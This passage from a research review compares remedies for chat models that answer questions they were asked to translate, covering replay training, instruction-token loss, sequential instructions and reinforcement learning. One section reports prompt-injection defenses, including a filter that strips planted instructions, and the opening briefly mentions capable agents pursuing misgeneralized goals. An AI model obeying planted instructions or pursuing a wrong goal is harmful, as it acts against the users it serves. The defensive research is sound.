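Like goal misgeneralization, the translation failure arises from training data that two different rules fit equally well, and the model often retains its skill. But the failure lacks the persistence that makes goal misgeneralization worrying. Langosco and colleagues consider a capable agent with the wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent one because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas a chat model that answers "Paris" instead of translating the question produces one wrong output and stops.

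## Remedies that have been tested

If a model that outputs "Paris" instead of a German translation can still translate, a remedy could preserve the model's existing behavior during further training, or add training examples in which the instruction determines the response, without teaching it German again. Researchers have tried both, as well as reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and filtering the text before the model reads it. Few of these experiments measured translation, and the general tests they used don't always show which failure a remedy prevents.

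### Replaying the original model's answers

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on short questions and answers to teach it new facts. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured what else this training changes. They trained one copy of each of three small instruction-tuned models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 question-answer pairs from energy and engineering documents, and another on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles published after the models' release.

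The models learned many of the facts. On 512 reworded questions, the share of answers accepted by a panel of three language models rose by an average of 15.2 percentage points. The table shows the results on five general tests, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Test | Change in score, points | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
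| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (Python functions) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | −0.4 | none | none |

MMLU is the exception because the researchers scored it by the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, so the model didn't have to write anything. The stable score suggests that the model kept its knowledge, but this way of scoring would miss any failure to write a proper answer.

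The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The tuned models gave short answers to other requests too. When a prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the tuned SmolLM3 wrote one eight-word sentence, which began with a capital letter. This is a milder form of format specialization than answering "True" to trivia questions, since the sentence does ask the friend to vote.

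Shi and colleagues also compared 60 tuned models from different training methods. Models whose responses had shortened more tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 for IFEval, 0.81 for MATH-500 and 0.84 for BIG-Bench Hard. These correlations don't show that short responses caused the errors, because a method that keeps a model close to its original state will preserve both length and accuracy, even if shortening does no harm.

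Other results suggest that response length is mostly a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. The standard fine-tuned models' pass rate on IFEval fell by 11 points for length constraints, but by at least 55 points for constraints on structure or specific content, such as a required opening. Responses much longer than the original model's also failed more often than responses close to its length.

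#### How the replay works

InstructReplay keeps the model's responses to ordinary instructions steady while it learns the new facts. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general prompts, divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. The researchers save these answers, cutting them off at 512 tokens. Each training step then combines 32 factual pairs with 32 saved answers, and training lowers the loss

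$$L=L_D+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$L_D$ is the ordinary loss on the factual answers, $r$ is a general prompt, and $z$ is the original model's saved answer to it. The formula compares the original model's probabilities $p_0$ with those of the model in training, $p_\theta$, at every token of that answer. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero where the two agree, so the penalty has no effect there. The researchers set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ to 0.25.

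The penalty acts directly only on the saved answers and affects other prompts through shared weights, so the choice of text to replay should matter a great deal. To test this, the researchers varied what the penalty covered while keeping $\lambda$ and the number of training steps fixed. "Decline" is the average fall over the five general tests, with any gain counted as zero.

| What the model replays | IFEval change | Response length relative to original | New facts gained | Decline |
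|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 0.11 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The factual answers | −43.3 | 0.19 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Its own text, generated without a prompt or chat template | −14.2 | 0.62 | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to the general prompts | −7.4 | 0.74 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Its own answers, matching only the saved tokens | −4.0 | 0.82 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Its own answers, matching all probabilities | −2.6 | 0.85 | 15.5 | 2.4 |

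All versions learned about the same number of facts, so they differ almost entirely in what they kept. Applying the penalty to the factual answers helped least, partly because training is meant to change those answers. That version also covered only about a tenth as many tokens as InstructReplay. The version with unprompted text is a fairer comparison because it used exactly as many tokens as InstructReplay, and its decline was still almost four times as large.

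Replaying the dataset's answers caused more than twice the decline that replaying the model's own answers did, with the same prompts and the same kind of loss. It also preserved the length of the mathematics solutions, but their accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for InstructReplay. This is further evidence that preserving length alone doesn't protect accuracy.

Shi and colleagues compared InstructReplay with seven other training methods, and it had the best balance of learning and forgetting in all six settings. LoRA, for example, halved the decline to 13.7 points but gained only 5.1 points on the new facts. InstructReplay's advantage over the strongest competitor was clear for the biomedical data. For the engineering data, the confidence intervals for this advantage included zero in all three models, even though the researchers had chosen $\lambda$ using two of those models.

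Replay requires a moderate amount of extra computation. It doubles the number of sequences in each training step and uses about 3 million saved tokens per model, but the biomedical training took at most 2.22 GPU-hours per model. The same saved answers can be reused for any number of subjects. Because the general tests resembled the replayed prompts, it remains unclear whether the method protects abilities absent from those prompts. It is also unclear whether the method works on models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

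InstructReplay has a more basic limit for the translation failure. It preserves whatever the original chat model does, and the researchers didn't remove wrong answers from the saved set. Replay protects the model against damage from later fine-tuning, but if instruction tuning taught the original model to answer questions that it should translate, replay will help it keep doing so.

### Training on the instruction as well as the response

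Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, changed the instruction tuning itself. The conventional loss counts only response tokens. They also counted the tokens of the instruction, leaving out the chat template's markers:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{template}}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction followed by the response. When responses are short, the conventional loss gives the model few tokens to learn from, which it can fit quickly. Training the model to predict the instruction as well gives it more varied text to fit, which should keep it from fitting the responses so closely.

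They tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets with each loss. In the table, each arrow goes from the conventional loss to the loss that includes instructions. The first column of results averages 18 general tests. The second gives the share of chat responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. The last covers only the general tests on word prediction in several languages and two sets of translation tasks.

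| Tuning data | General tests | Chat, % preferred | Multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus Alpaca 5k | 45.3 → 47.5 | 16.3 → 19.5 | 57.2 → 56.6 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 3k | 46.6 → 49.0 | 13.4 → 15.1 | 57.5 → 57.5 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 45.5 → 48.0 | 21.5 → 30.8 | 56.6 → 55.3 |
| LESS TydiQA | 48.2 → 48.7 | 5.1 → 10.1 | 56.8 → 56.1 |
| LESS MMLU Chat | 47.2 → 47.8 | 4.4 → 9.8 | 57.4 → 56.3 |
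| LESS BBH ICL | 48.3 → 49.2 | 36.2 → 44.2 | 62.0 → 56.7 |
| LIMA | 48.8 → 49.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 | 58.3 → 58.2 |

The untuned base model averaged 49.3 on the general tests, so conventional tuning lowered the average by between 0.5 and 4 points. The new loss function recovered part of this drop or, with LIMA, all of it. Chat quality improved with six of the seven datasets. The gains were largest for datasets with long instructions and short responses, and for small datasets.

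Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. After tuning on LIMA, the model trained with the new loss function was slightly worse at predicting LIMA's responses (a loss of 1.45 against 1.37) but better at predicting responses from Tulu V2, a different instruction dataset (1.17 against 1.32). This is good evidence that the model generalized better to new data, though a strict test of overfitting would need unseen examples from LIMA.

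The multilingual scores give no reason to expect better translation. They fell with six datasets and stayed level with the seventh. Because the scores average translation and word prediction, it is unclear which was responsible. There is also little reason to expect this training loss to stop a model from answering the text it should translate. The extra terms measure how well the model predicts the prompt, but only its response depends on whether it follows the instruction or answers the question.

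#### A penalty for leaving the base model

Shi and colleagues also tried the conventional loss with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the 9,000 Dolly examples, the penalty raised the average on general tests from 45.5 to 49.3, the same as the base model's. But in a harder chat comparison, against GPT-4's responses, it lowered the win rate from 2.28 to 0.04 percent with Dolly and from 2.58 to 0.06 percent with LIMA. The base model's win rate was 0.01 percent. The penalty protected the benchmark scores by preventing most of the instruction tuning from taking effect.

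InstructReplay also penalizes drift from a reference model, but it gets the opposite result because its reference is a finished chat model answering general instructions. A drift penalty preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad, so a base model is a poor reference for a developer who wants to change how the model responds. Function-vector-guided training is more selective because it mainly stabilizes the activations that represent a task, but it too can preserve only what the earlier model had.

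### Learning to translate and then answer

Other researchers have changed the training data so that a response must carry out more than one task. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, began by asking models to repeat a question and then answer it. Llama 3 8B, tuned on the public Alpaca instructions, did both in 27 of 100 cases. It repeated the question in 33 cases and answered it in 69, so it often skipped the simpler task and only answered. Meta's tuned version of the same model did both in 97 cases, which suggests that the weakness came from the Alpaca data.

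In the main translation experiment, the researchers took Alpaca instructions that came with a text and translated a third of the English texts into Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish. They added an instruction to translate the text into English before doing the original task, and the training responses contained both results. They then tested the models on questions about passages in ten languages, six of which were not in the translation examples. The last column shows how often the model attempted both steps, estimated from word overlap with reference texts.

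| Base model | Tuning | Correct answers, % | Followed both steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Sequential | 36.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 38.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sequential | 44.7 | 75.7 |

After ordinary tuning, Llama almost always skipped the translation the prompt asked for. Sequential tuning largely corrected this and also improved the answers. The results varied in new languages. Llama followed both steps 82 percent of the time in Turkish, while Mistral did so only 5 percent of the time in Thai.

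Tuning a model on chains of related tasks helps even when the training set contains no extra response text. In a broader version of the experiment, Hu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to turn ordinary Alpaca instructions into such chains. They then cut this set down until it had as many response tokens as the original. The model tuned on it still answered 49.6 percent of the multilingual questions correctly, compared with 38.5 percent for ordinary tuning. They also broke the chains into 98,000 separate examples. On a test of chained instructions, the model tuned on the separate examples won 11.9 percent of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the model tuned on intact chains won 50.3 percent. The tasks were the same, so the model tuned on chains must have learned something from seeing several tasks in one prompt.

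The skill also transferred to similar instructions. When asked to paraphrase a question and then answer it, a Mistral model trained to repeat questions but not to paraphrase them complied in 96 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent after ordinary tuning. Its accuracy on plain questions was 56 percent instead of 61, but with 100 questions a difference this size could easily be chance.

Building the data requires a translation system or a strong language model, and the longer outputs make the model slower to use. Every translation example in the main experiment continued with another task, and the researchers didn't test whether the model would stop after translating when a user wanted only a translation. Some models in IHEval already translated the text and performed another task when given conflicting instructions. Sequential tuning could make that error more common unless the data also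 includes prompts that ask only for a translation. Marking the examples that depend on the supplied text has a similar aim but doesn't change the tasks.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the stored response. In the card game that Jin and colleagues used, four numbers can often make 24 in several ways, but the loss penalizes every correct formula except the stored one. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own solutions and rewards any correct one, so it should put less pressure on the model to copy the details of its training responses.

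Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from many checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. For Llama, reinforcement learning restored some of the accuracy lost under the changed card values only if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. It generally didn't beat the peak accuracy that fine-tuning had reached at checkpoint 140. The table shows some of the results for Qwen, which was trained with a different reinforcement learning method.

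| Starting checkpoint | Original rules, % correct | Changed rules, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 → 20.6 | 19.7 → 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 → 33.3 | 15.4 → 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 → 47.7 | 14.1 → 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 → 63.3 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 → 60.3 | 17.5 → 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 61.1 → 67.5 | 14.1 → 7.7 |

The test had only 234 hands, so the largest gain, at checkpoint 800, amounts to 13 hands. The pattern across checkpoints is more convincing, because reinforcement learning helped at all eight checkpoints tested from 400 to 1,100 and hurt at the other eight. Jin and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures to learn from. The model rarely succeeds early in fine-tuning, and later its outputs vary too little for it to find better ones.

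Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has done less to restore instruction following than other abilities. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning lowered its average on six tests outside mathematics from 55.3 to 51.1, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 54.6. Most of the recovery came from tests of knowledge and truthfulness, and two of the knowledge scores passed their earlier values. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, regained only 0.2 of the 9 points it had lost, and about 1 of 7 in a 3-billion-parameter model. This isn't surprising, because a correct solution earns the reward whether or not the model can follow an unrelated instruction.

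This remedy also takes a lot of compute. One run of reinforcement learning in the card game used four H100 GPUs for 24 hours. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier would take less compute and often gave better results outside the training task, but a developer needs a separate test with different rules or tasks to know when to stop.

Jin and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to prevent the loss during fine-tuning. A weight matrix $W$ acts most strongly along certain directions, which its top singular vectors describe. The researchers collected $k$ of these directions in the matrices $U_k$ and $V_k$ and removed them from each gradient $G$:

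$$\widetilde G=(I-U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I-V_kV_k^\top)$$

This remedy raised accuracy under the changed rules from 6.0 to 11.5 percent at checkpoint 800 without lowering accuracy under the original ones, but it made almost no difference at checkpoint 1,100.

### Separating instructions from the text

Developers can also train a model to distinguish the instruction from the text it should work on, using an explicit signal that the methods above lack. In one approach, every prompt has a marked field for the instruction and another for the text. Some training examples put a competing instruction in the text field, and the correct response continues the original task. In another approach, the model learns to prioritize a developer's system message over a user's message, and both over the contents of a document.

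Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that training a model to follow only the user's instruction is effective and has almost no side effects when developers do it well. This training requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model from another developer can't use it. They therefore built a filter that works with any model. The filter is a small language model that reads the trusted instruction along with the text, removes instructions that don't belong in the text, and passes the rest on.

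The filter needs to see the task because many commands in a text are harmless. An email with a list of things to do consists mostly of commands, and a filter that deleted them all would leave little to summarize. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their filter on pairs of original and cleaned texts, some of which contained nothing to remove. Averaged over three sets of tests, it cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 40 percent to about 2 percent, and the main model's usefulness fell by about 1 percent. With a competing filter, 5.9 percent of planted instructions succeeded and usefulness fell by 4.1 percent. Wang and colleagues didn't test the most elaborate automated attacks, which they expect could still get through.

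A filter of this kind can't help when the text contains only a harmless question. In "Translate into German: What is the capital of France?", the question is all there is to translate, so a good filter should leave it in. The main model then receives the same prompt as it would without the filter, and is just as likely to answer "Paris".

Training on marked fields could help, depending on what the model learns. If all the examples contain planted commands, the model might learn to treat everything in the text field as material to work on, or only to disregard text that looks like an attack. Both rules fit the examples, but a model that learned the second may still answer an ordinary question in that field instead of performing the task on it. Developers could encourage the first rule by adding examples that pair plain questions in the text field with responses that translate, shorten or proofread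 them.

Ranking instructions may not be enough, since performance dropped in IHEval's plain setting even though the instruction to translate already had the higher rank there. But the benchmark compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of training on ranked instructions.

### Cost, type of failure and translation

The table also includes four approaches from earlier experiments. ProMoT stores the training format in a removable prompt. Another approach mixes in pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The other two are function-vector-guided training and fine-tuning a model for translation.

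| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it addresses | Evidence on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the model's own answers | Twice as many sequences per step | Forced format after further fine-tuning | Translation prompts in the replayed data, but no translation test |
| Loss on instruction tokens | Very little | Close fit to short responses | Multilingual average slightly lower |
| Penalty for leaving the base model | Running the base model alongside | Lower benchmark scores, at the expense of chat | Only within a general average |
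| Sequential instructions | New data and longer outputs | Skipping one of several requested tasks | Models translate before answering far more often |
| Reinforcement learning | Many GPU-hours and a careful choice of checkpoint | Poor transfer to changed rules | None |
| Filtering the text | A second model for every input | Obeying planted instructions | No separate result |
| ProMoT | An extra training stage for each task | Forced format | Large gains in German and Romanian |
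| Pretraining text | More training data | Lower benchmark scores after reinforcement learning | French to English was among the tests |
| Function-vector-guided training | Finding and steadying task activations | Interference from recently trained tasks | No test of translating questions |
| Fine-tuning for translation | Less response to the user's wording | Replaced task | Better than general models against planted instructions, though in different models |

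Of the remedies for a forced format, ProMoT and InstructReplay have the best evidence. They suit different situations, since ProMoT was tested on base models trained on a single task, while InstructReplay starts from a chat model whose existing behavior is worth keeping. When a model replaces the task it was given with another, sequential instructions come closest to a direct remedy, because they made models do a translation they had been skipping. But the final output still had to include an answer, so the test doesn't show that a model can translate a question without answering it.

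Of these remedies, only fine-tuning for translation has been tested on plain questions. In that test, at the 2024 competition, the specialized systems did no better than general-purpose models with examples in the prompt. InstructReplay would be easy to test in the same way, since a fifth of its replayed prompts already ask for translations. Researchers could give the original, fine-tuned and replay-trained models the same questions to translate, with no example in the prompt, and count how many each answers instead of translating.
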